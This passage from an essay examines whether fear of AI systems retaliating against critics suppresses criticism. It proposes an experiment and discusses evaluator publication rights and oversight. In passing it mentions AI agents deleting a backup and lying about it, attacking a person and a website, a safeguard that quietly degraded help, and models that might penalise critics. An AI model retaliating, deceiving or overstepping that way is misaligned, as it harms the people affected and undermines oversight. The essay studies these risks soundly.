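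A critic might therefore write more criticism, or harsher criticism, so that a model learns from it. Gwern's advice to write for future models encourages writing with this aim, though not necessarily harshness.

The experiments with machine audiences are easier to reconcile if we look at what people thought the machine would do with their words:

| Experiment | Did the machine judge people? | Did it keep what they did? | Did it pass on a verdict? | What people did |
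|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratch and colleagues | Apparently not | Not mentioned | No | Felt freer to speak |
| Treiman and colleagues | No | Yes, as training data | No | Set an example for it |
| Schlund and Zitek | Yes | Not mentioned | Only to the people it watched | Produced less and complained elsewhere |
| Goergen and colleagues | Yes | Long enough to decide | Yes, by selecting applicants | Gave it what they thought it wanted |

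People were open with a machine that did not seem to judge them, and adjusted their behavior for one that was grading them. But this explanation is only a reasonable guess, because the experiments also differed in many other ways, including the task, the country and the decade.

Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call center where either an AI or a person analyzed their calls. When the analysis was meant to evaluate them, people felt less free under the AI than under a person (2.49 versus 2.85 on a 7-point scale). When it was meant only to give them helpful feedback, the difference disappeared (3.18 versus 3.03).

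Someone who is afraid to criticize AI imagines a system that judges them, remembers what they said and perhaps tells an employer. This situation is closer to the hiring experiments than to the medical interviews, so the finding that people confide in machines is little reason to dismiss the fear. The same person may confide in a chatbot and still delete a tweet criticizing it.

### A protocol for criticism of AI

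To test the fear itself, researchers should have people write a public comment on AI and vary only what they believe about its readers. The experiment could run as follows:

1. A few days beforehand, participants answer questions about their views on AI, their use of it and what they have published, mixed in with questions on other subjects. Goergen and colleagues used a similar gap so that background questions wouldn't influence the experiment.
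2. In the main session, participants read two fact sheets, one about a real chatbot and one about a real airline. Each lists documented faults and strengths.
3. They learn who will read their comments, and answer a simple question to show that they have read this information.
4. They can write a comment about the chatbot, the airline, both or neither. The pay is the same, and the order of the two subjects is random.
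5. They choose whether to sign with their real name, a pseudonym or nothing.
6. After submitting a comment, they can offer part of their pay to have it removed.
7. They answer questions about who they think will read it, and the researchers explain the study.

Everyone learns that 200 volunteers will read the comments on a private website. The next sentence depends on the group:

| Group | Sentence about other readers |
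|---|---|
| People only | We will not give your comments to any AI system. |
| Training, no name | We will also train an AI model on your comments, after removing your name. |
| Training, with name | We will also train an AI model on your comments, with the name you sign. |
| Agent with memory | An AI agent will also read your comments, with the name you sign, and remember them when it interviews you next month. |
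| No mention of AI | We will also email you a copy of your comments. |

Every group needs the same human audience because even harmless human readers change what people do. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people answered questions with the help of an AI's suggestions. Some of them knew that a member of the research team would review how much they used the AI, though the review didn't affect their pay. When the AI's suggestion differed from their first answer, the control group accepted it 79% of the time, and the reviewed group's rate was 6.9 percentage points lower. Only 110 people in each group were enough to detect the embarrassment of being seen to rely on a machine.

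The comparison between the two training groups is the most useful part of the experiment, and the researchers should name it as their main comparison before they collect any data. As in the earlier comparison of signed and anonymous posts, other worries about training data and the wish to teach a model should affect both groups about equally, but only the second group has reason to expect that a model could connect the criticism with them. The researchers can then use the agent group to test whether writers are more intimidated by a machine that will actually interact with them than by one that only learns from the text.

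The last group is told nothing about AI, like most people who post online. If the people-only group writes more criticism than this group, some participants already feared AI readers before the experiment. The difference between the two groups is the best estimate of how much criticism this fear already suppresses, although people probably worry less about writing on a private website than on the open web.

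The main outcome is the share of each group that submits a critical comment about the chatbot. People who write nothing, or who leave once they learn who will read their comments, stay in the total and count as not submitting one. If researchers analyzed only the people who finished, the sample might be unusually bold because the most frightened people had dropped out.

One person should black out any phrases that reveal which group a comment came from, such as a greeting to an AI reader. Two other people, who don't know the group, should then decide whether the comment is critical and how harsh it is. A language model would be faster than human coders, but the researchers have promised the people-only group that no AI will see their comments.

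The coders can also use a distinction from *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, which treats editing out risky details as moderate self-censorship, and not posting, deleting a post or leaving the site as extreme. Moderate self-censorship is hard to detect without knowing what the writer would otherwise have said. In a variant of the experiment, participants could write their comments, learn who will read them and then revise. Their first drafts would directly record what they wanted to say. But participants who are told about an AI and then given a chance to edit will easily guess what the study is about.

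In *AI and Online Interactions*, a registered trial with 1,000 planned participants, people write a post and then bid to have it withdrawn. The bid measures in dollars how much they mind leaving the post up, which a yes-or-no decision can't do. But anyone too frightened to comment has nothing to withdraw, so the average bid could be lowest in the group that was most afraid.

The airline comments again separate fear of criticizing AI from a general dislike of machine readers. In an invented example, criticism of the chatbot is five points lower in the named training group than in the unnamed one, and criticism of the airline is one point lower. Four of the five points are then specific to criticism of AI.

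### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose that 40% of people in the unnamed training group post criticism of the chatbot, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% in the named group, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Each group then needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.35 × 0.65) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 people

The five groups together need about 7,350 people, fewer than Goergen and colleagues recruited across their studies. Comparing all three AI groups with the people-only group while keeping the overall risk of a false positive at 5% would require about 1,960 people per group.

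Even a successful experiment of this size would give only a rough estimate. If the observed fall is five points, the margin of error would put the true fall between about 1.5 and 8.5 points, so fear could be suppressing anywhere from 4% to 21% of the criticism.

The study needs many more participants if different people comment on the chatbot and the airline. Detecting a five-point fall that is specific to AI then takes nearly 3,000 people in each of four groups, or about 11,900 for the main comparison alone. If the same people comment on both, the researchers can subtract each person's general tendency to complain, and about 1,490 people per group are enough, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between criticizing one and criticizing the other.

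Disbelief further increases the sample size needed. If only 60% of participants believe what they read about the AI, and the rest write as usual, a true five-point effect will appear as three points. Detecting that would take about 4,130 people per group. The researchers can recover the original effect by keeping everyone in the analysis and dividing the result by the share who believed, which here turns three points back into five. They shouldn't exclude the doubters, as Gratch and colleagues did, because the people who believe that an AI remembers them may be the most anxious to begin with.

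To find that share, researchers should wait until participants have written their comments, then ask them who will read the comments and how likely it is, from 0 to 100%, that an AI will connect the comments with the person who wrote them. Asking earlier would act as another warning. The simple question in step 3 is also necessary, because people often skip this kind of information. In a follow-up to the ultimatum game experiments, most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI without reading how the AI would use them, and those who didn't read the details behaved much like people who had never heard of the training.

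### What could go wrong

Participants may guess what the researchers expect, and write milder comments to oblige them or harsher ones to defy them. The airline comments and a dull study title, such as "Comments on products and services", help to hide the purpose. Researchers can also measure how much guessing matters by telling one small extra group that they expect people to be less critical when an AI is reading, and another that they expect people to be more critical. If the two groups write similar comments, guesses about the purpose can't explain a large effect in the main experiment.

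Telling people about an AI reader may also create a fear that they wouldn't otherwise have had. The experiment would then measure the effect of a warning, which could be far larger than the effect of a worry that writers rarely think about. The group that hears nothing about AI is therefore important. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some writers learned that an AI detection tool would analyze their text. The notice was plain, with a yellow label instead of a large red banner, partly because alarming people could make them defiant or too anxious to behave naturally. Notices about an AI reader should be equally plain and shouldn't hint at any penalty.

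An experiment can also fail because its AI isn't frightening enough. Researchers can truthfully say that they will train a small model on participants' writing, but they can't promise that the next version of ChatGPT will learn anyone's name. Someone who fears only powerful future systems might write freely for the small model, so a null result would be weak evidence about how that person behaves on the open web.

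An hour-long experiment can't reproduce habits that people formed over years. Someone who stopped writing about AI in 2023 may happily comment on a chatbot when a researcher asks, but not otherwise. Reactions can also change with repetition. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients tried harder over time to make a good impression on an animated character, while patients who used a text-based system tried less. Inviting the same people back every month for a year, and showing them the same notice each time, would show whether the effect grows or fades.

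Studies of people's own accounts would be even more realistic, because they would look at posts people would have written anyway. In Tech Policy Press, the computer scientist Koustuv Saha recalls, without giving figures, that some participants in one of his studies posted less, expressed less emotion and chose more "appropriate" language when they knew he was monitoring their social media. Researchers could adapt this by asking writers who already publish about AI to let a randomly chosen half of their next 20 posts go into a training corpus, and telling them before they start each post whether it will be included.

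Paid participants are the easiest people to recruit, but they are among the least relevant. Goergen and colleagues found most of theirs on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Few Prolific users are likely to publish criticism of AI, and they lose little by withholding a comment written for a study. Some may have a chatbot write the comment, in which case the experiment measures how cautiously the chatbot writes. Recording how the text was typed would catch many of these comments.

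People who already write about AI would be better participants, but there are too few of them to fill five large groups. With 300 people in each of two groups, the experiment could reliably detect only a fall from 40% to about 29% or lower. A sensible compromise is to run the full experiment on the public and only the two training groups on established critics. If the results for critics fall within the range found for the public, that would be weak evidence that the larger study applies to them, because the sample of critics is so small.

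### Deception and debriefing

Schlund and Zitek used a fake AI monitor. Gratch and colleagues told some people that a human was controlling an automatic interviewer, and told others that a human-controlled interviewer was automatic. Both teams explained the truth afterward. Deception makes an experiment cheaper and lets researchers describe a far more powerful AI than they could build.

Deceiving participants about who will read their text would be a bad choice here. Participants who discover that one notice was false will doubt the next one, and critics of AI talk to each other on a few forums, so word would spread before the study ended. The worst deception would be falsely promising a group that only people will read their text, because someone who fears AI readers might then write something they would never have let a model see.

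Goergen and colleagues showed that an experiment can work without deceiving participants about who will assess them. They had real procedures for an algorithm and a person to assess the ranking task. Researchers could likewise train a small model on the comments and set up an agent that keeps notes and conducts the interviews. They would have to keep the model and the comments private so that no employer could find them, and prevent the agent from using its notes for anything else.

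Informed consent is harder to arrange. If the consent form listed every possible reader, all the groups would learn that an AI might read their comments, including the group that isn't supposed to hear about AI. The form could instead say that participants will be told about any special readers before they write, and that they can stop at any time with full pay. Researchers must then keep the comments of the group that wasn't told about AI from any AI reader, including a language model used for later analysis.

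The researchers should debrief everyone before training the model, because comments are hard to remove from a model once it has learned from them. They should explain the groups, return any money that people offered for removal, and let anyone withdraw a comment for free. Members of the agent group should be able to cancel the interview and have the notes deleted.

The debriefing shouldn't promise that no AI will ever penalize anyone for a comment, because the researchers don't know that. They can describe what audits have found and where those audits fall short. A week later, they should ask all the groups how likely an AI system is to treat them worse someday for something they published. If the participants who faced the agent give higher answers than the people-only group, the debriefing has failed to undo the fear that the experiment caused.

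## Consequences for safety discussion and oversight

An effect too small to notice across the population could still matter if it silenced the few hundred people who best understand the newest AI systems. People who expect powerful AI soon have the most reason to warn others, but also the most reason to fear a future system that punishes people for old posts. Someone who puts the chance of such a system at 60% expects thirty times the penalty of someone who puts it at 2%, if they agree about everything else.

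The same belief is also a reason to speak. A person who thinks AI could kill everyone within ten years may not care much about a rejected job application. Yitz also reasoned that silence offers no protection from a hostile AI. Nobody has measured which motive is stronger, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

### What a reader of the public record would get wrong

Suppose that 2% of the public withhold criticism of AI because they fear AI judgement, but 20% of a group of 500 specialists do. Of these specialists, 300 think a new model is unsafe and would all say so publicly if they weren't afraid. The 100 who hold back all come from these 300, so 200 speak. Someone who counts their statements will conclude that 40% of the specialists think the model is unsafe, when the true figure is 60%.

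A poll of the public wouldn't reveal the mistake. If the country has 250 million adults, a random sample of 2,000 has about a 1 in 250 chance of including one of the specialists. A careful reader who assumed that specialists hold back at the public's rate would add ten people to the 200 and still think most specialists weren't worried.

The reader could also misjudge who is worried. Suppose that 200 of the specialists expect powerful AI soon, and that nearly all the silence comes from them:

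| Specialists | Think the model is unsafe | Hold back | Speak | Apparent share worried | True share worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 who expect powerful AI soon | 180 | 90 | 90 | 45% | 90% |
| 300 who don't | 120 | 10 | 110 | 37% | 40% |

Expecting powerful AI soon more than doubles the share of specialists who think the model is unsafe, but on the public record it appears to make little difference.

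Trends can mislead in the same way, because an advance in AI may make specialists both more worried and more afraid to speak. If the number who think the latest model is unsafe rises from 300 to 350 the next year, and the number of them who hold back rises from 100 to 150, the number who speak will still be 200. Concern will seem unchanged even though it grew by a sixth.

How much information the public loses also depends on how many people have it. If three specialists know of a fault and each has an independent 20% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If only one specialist knows, the chance is 20%. The 0.8% is probably too low, because people who share a fear tend to go quiet together. General warnings about AI would therefore still reach the public despite considerable fear, because thousands of people can write them, but reports of a specific fault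 that only a few people have seen are more likely to be lost.

### How silence would reach the people who oversee AI

Users are one source of incident reports. In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic asks them to report inaccurate, biased or harmful answers by email or with a thumbs-down button. Someone who thinks Claude might hold a grudge may not want to press a button inside Claude. If fear reduces the number of reports, a regulator who counts them will think the model has improved. The regulator can check for this by comparing the reports with the faults its own testers find.

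Very few people write independent evaluations, and their findings can be very influential. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, published two documents about Anthropic on November 5, 2026. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the first, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, alarmed people in the field, and some in the field are calling for new regulation. In the second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A nervous author could have written "conceivable" instead of "plausible", and no outsider would have known. In a team of six, one cautious person can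 change the wording of a finding, though there's no sign that anyone at METR did this.

Expert surveys can lose their most worried respondents. If 100 of 500 experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% and the other 400 put it at 5%, the average is 14%. If half of the worried group don't reply, the average falls to 10%, but the median is 5% in both cases. Reporting only the median would hide both the missing replies and the existence of the worried group.

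People who give evidence to legislators are usually named, and their evidence usually stays on the record permanently. Some specialists accept this, including Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, who has spoken to the US Senate about misaligned AI. But legislators are more likely to invite people whose work they have heard of, so specialists who keep quiet in public will probably never be asked to testify.

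Finally, the public record becomes training text for AI models. Suppose an official asks a chatbot what share of specialists thought the model in the example was unsafe. Working from the specialists' published statements, the chatbot would answer 40%, and it could not mention a fault that nobody had described. If the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is right, less text about dangerous AI might make models behave slightly better, but companies can get that benefit by filtering their own training data.

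### Remedies for each part of the fear

A remedy can prevent any of the four steps that lead from a post to a penalty (reading the post, identifying its author, judging the author and acting on that judgment), but it will change what people write only if they believe it works.

Anonymous reporting makes authors harder to identify. It works best for short factual reports, such as "the agent deleted the backup and then denied it", because they contain little personal style for a model to recognize. It works badly when only a few people saw the incident. Readers also can't judge an anonymous author's expertise, so a trusted organization should check the report, rewrite it to remove the author's style, and publish it under its own name.

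**Venues closed to crawlers** stop some AI systems from reading posts, but they also hide the posts from people. If a forum shows posts only to logged-in members, they won't appear in search engines, so a journalist or legislator who doesn't know the forum exists won't find them. A warning might then reach 500 members instead of 20,000 readers. That is still better than the author writing nothing, but the public loses out if the author would have published openly anyway. Closed pages therefore make sense as an option that people who would otherwise write nothing can choose for a single post, but they make little sense as a forum's default.

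**Published tests of how models treat critics** address the third step, and partly the fourth. An audit that finds no penalty for criticism gives a nervous writer a reason to speak, although no test of today's models can reassure someone who fears a system from 2040. An audit that finds a penalty shows the developer what to fix. The evidence has to be public, because a person who distrusts AI companies won't be reassured by a company's summary. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI's agents on the website Hugging Face, makes a similar case for all research on AI risk in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra argues that outsiders should have to trust only that evaluators aren't lying, not that their judgement calls are right. Published evidence also lets rival companies copy what works, brings in scientists who gain less from fast progress,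 and exposes evaluators who are too friendly to the companies.

**Developers' commitments** can cover the last two steps. A company could promise to test each new model for bias against its critics and publish the results. Some of Anthropic's rules already help, though it wrote them for other purposes. Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to unmask anonymous people or compile dossiers on them in order to harass them. It also forbids scoring people's trustworthiness without telling them or getting their consent. If Claude screens job applicants, a qualified person must review its recommendation and the applicants must be told that AI was involved. Operators are responsible for what their agents do, so an operator whose agent harassed a critic would be breaking the rules even without having ordered it.

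These rules bind only people who use Anthropic's products, and a tired recruiter may approve whatever score Claude suggests. Outsiders also can't easily see whether a model is following a company's promises. In June 2026, Willison (2026) described an outcry over a safeguard that limited Claude's help with some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. The safeguard makes it harder to dismiss people who worry that a model might quietly give them worse help, though it isn't evidence that Claude mistreats critics, because it targeted a type of request. Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, which shows that public criticism can change how a company's models behave.

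### What evaluators can publish

Most of the detailed evidence about AI risk is inside the companies, so an outside evaluator's right to publish may matter more than any blogger's willingness to speak. Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their terms for outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company.

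The terms differ in important ways. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older terms. The newer terms appear in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and a statement by Apollo quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

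| Agreement | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Anthropic, older terms | Anything, including the whole review | Nothing, if Anthropic uses its veto |
| METR and Anthropic, newer terms | Any non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo and OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | How redactions limit its conclusions |
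| Transluce and OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results about models that only OpenAI uses | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

The number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's freedom. Under the older terms, Anthropic had the right to censor Jurkovic and colleagues but removed nothing. However, they had seen only its internal risk report. Under the newer terms, METR saw far more, but it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. Readers learned METR's conclusions and that most of the best evidence was missing, but they couldn't check the reasoning in the way Cotra recommends.

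OpenAI's agreements give its employees little protection, because anyone worried about a model would more or less have to raise it with OpenAI's knowledge. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

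The right to discuss the terms themselves has already proved useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called OpenAI's agreement to this essential to the project. Less than three weeks later, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Whoever is right, the public learned of the dispute while it could still be settled. An evaluator that hopes for a second contract still has a reason to soften its complaints, though Transluce has slightly reduced that pressure by refusing payment for its pilot.

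Publication rights protect evaluators from companies but do little to reduce fear of AI systems. They help with that fear mainly when an organization signs the findings without naming individual authors. For anyone who wants overseers to know more, securing these rights is probably still more useful than reducing the fear, because Anthropic withheld more evidence about AI risk in one set of redactions than anyone has shown fear of AI judgement to have suppressed.

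### Anthropic's ban on cruelty to its models

Since November 12, 2026, Anthropic has prohibited "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". The exemptions for pushback and research are in the announcement, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), but not in the policy itself. In the passage quoted in *sticks and stones and chatbots* (Davies, 2026), Anthropic explained that the rule covers only extreme cases in which users are repeatedly cruel for no discernible purpose, and does not cover ordinary frustration, pushback, dark themes in fiction, or testing and research.

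The rule against cruelty to Claude applies to what people type into Anthropic's products. It doesn't cover an essay that calls Claude a menace, however cruel the essay is, unless the writer abused Claude while producing it. Researchers face more risk because a separate rule bans jailbreaking without Anthropic's permission. A researcher who insults Claude for hours to see whether its safety training breaks down is exempt from the cruelty rule but may be violating the jailbreaking rule.

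Most of the published objections aren't about criticism. Slashdot summarized complaints that the rule treats software as a person, encourages unhealthy attachments and interferes with a product people have paid for. Davies thinks that if Claude can suffer from insults, Anthropic should design it not to, perhaps by telling it that words can never hurt it. He ends by assuring any future Roko's basilisk that he doesn't care what happens to digital copies of himself. The joke suggests he expects readers to be familiar with the fear, but he published the criticism anyway.

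There is still a reasonable argument that the rule could discourage criticism. "Needless" is vague, and Schauer's account of chilling effects predicts that people will avoid even permitted behaviour when a rule's limits are unclear. The main enforcement is also unusual because the system that received the abuse, Claude, decides whether it was abuse and ends the conversation. For someone who already suspects that models resent their critics, this officially confirms that a model can judge its users and act on that judgement. Anthropic can also warn users or suspend their accounts, and people who test models for a living need access to them.

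However, losing a conversation is a tiny penalty, the exemptions are broad, and Anthropic expects hardly any users to be affected. I expect the rule to make a few users more polite in private and to have almost no effect on published criticism. Anthropic could remove much of the remaining doubt by copying the exemptions into the policy itself, where a worried researcher would look for them. It could also publish how often Claude ends conversations, which nobody outside the company knows, as Goa (2026) points out in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*.

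### Reasons to leave the subject alone

The simplest objection is that the fear is too rare to deserve attention. This is probably right for the public, since criticism of AI is plentiful and there is better evidence that employers and lawyers silence people. Nobody knows whether it is right for specialists, but researchers could find out with a few weeks of interviews. If they interviewed a random 150 of the 500 specialists and none had held back because of AI readers, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the group had done so, provided that people answered honestly. Because the problem may not exist, these interviews would be a proportionate response, but a new government office would not.

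Publicizing the fear may also spread it. People who had never thought about AI systems taking revenge may start to, and those who learn that their colleagues are keeping quiet may do the same. But secrecy can also draw attention to an idea, as happened when Yudkowsky's ban on discussing Roko's basilisk made it famous. Researchers can limit the harm by reporting how many people were not afraid and leaving out frightening anecdotes that add nothing to the numbers. They could also measure whether publicity spreads the fear by showing the results to a random half of a panel, then asking the whole panel a month later how likely they think an AI is to punish them.

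Anyone who measures self-censorship should count lost facts and warnings separately from lost insults, and worry only about the facts and warnings. Some people favor restraint, perhaps because they consider it good manners or agree with the Slashdot commenter who warned that models trained on cruel conversations could become cruel. Another commenter replied that constant praise for bad work might do a model just as much harm. Both points are plausible, but neither is a reason to withhold a fact. A reviewer who changes "this worthless machine lies" to "it invented four of the ten cases it cited" is kinder to the model and more useful to the reader.

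### What to measure each year

A university or a government AI institute could monitor the problem with a small budget. It would need five measurements:

1. The share of specialists who withheld or weakened a substantive criticism of AI in the past year because an AI system might read it.
2. The penalty that the newest models impose on critics of AI, compared with people who criticize another industry just as harshly.
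3. Confirmed cases in which an AI system acted against someone because of their criticism. The attack on Scott Shambaugh wouldn't count, since he was obstructing the agent.
4. The access that companies refused to evaluators, and the redactions that affected evaluators' conclusions. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using a shared standard called AEF-1, which would make agreements easier to compare.
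5. The number of conversations that models ended because of abuse, and the share of a sample, reviewed with users' consent, that contained only criticism or testing.

The thresholds for action are a matter of judgement, but the institute should publish them before it sees any results. For specialists, a sensible trigger would be a 95% interval that lies entirely above 5%. With 250 replies from a list of 500, about 20 people, or 8%, would be enough to meet it. For models, the trigger could be a penalty of at least two percentage points in a hiring test that a second team reproduces. A single confirmed case of retaliation for criticism should be enough to prompt an investigation.

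The right response depends on the first two measurements together:

| | Models don't penalize critics | Models penalize critics |
|---|---|---|
| **Few specialists hold back** | Survey less often | Developers fix the models and publish new tests |
| **Many specialists hold back** | Publish the test results, and ask what would reassure people | Open a protected reporting channel at once, and fix the models |

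If specialists hold back even though models treat critics fairly, more tests of current models may not help, because the specialists may fear future systems. An organization that publishes their warnings under its own name would help them more. If three consecutive annual surveys find that fewer than 2% of specialists hold back, and models treat critics fairly, the institute should stop the surveys, because each one raises the fear with 500 people who mostly don't have it.
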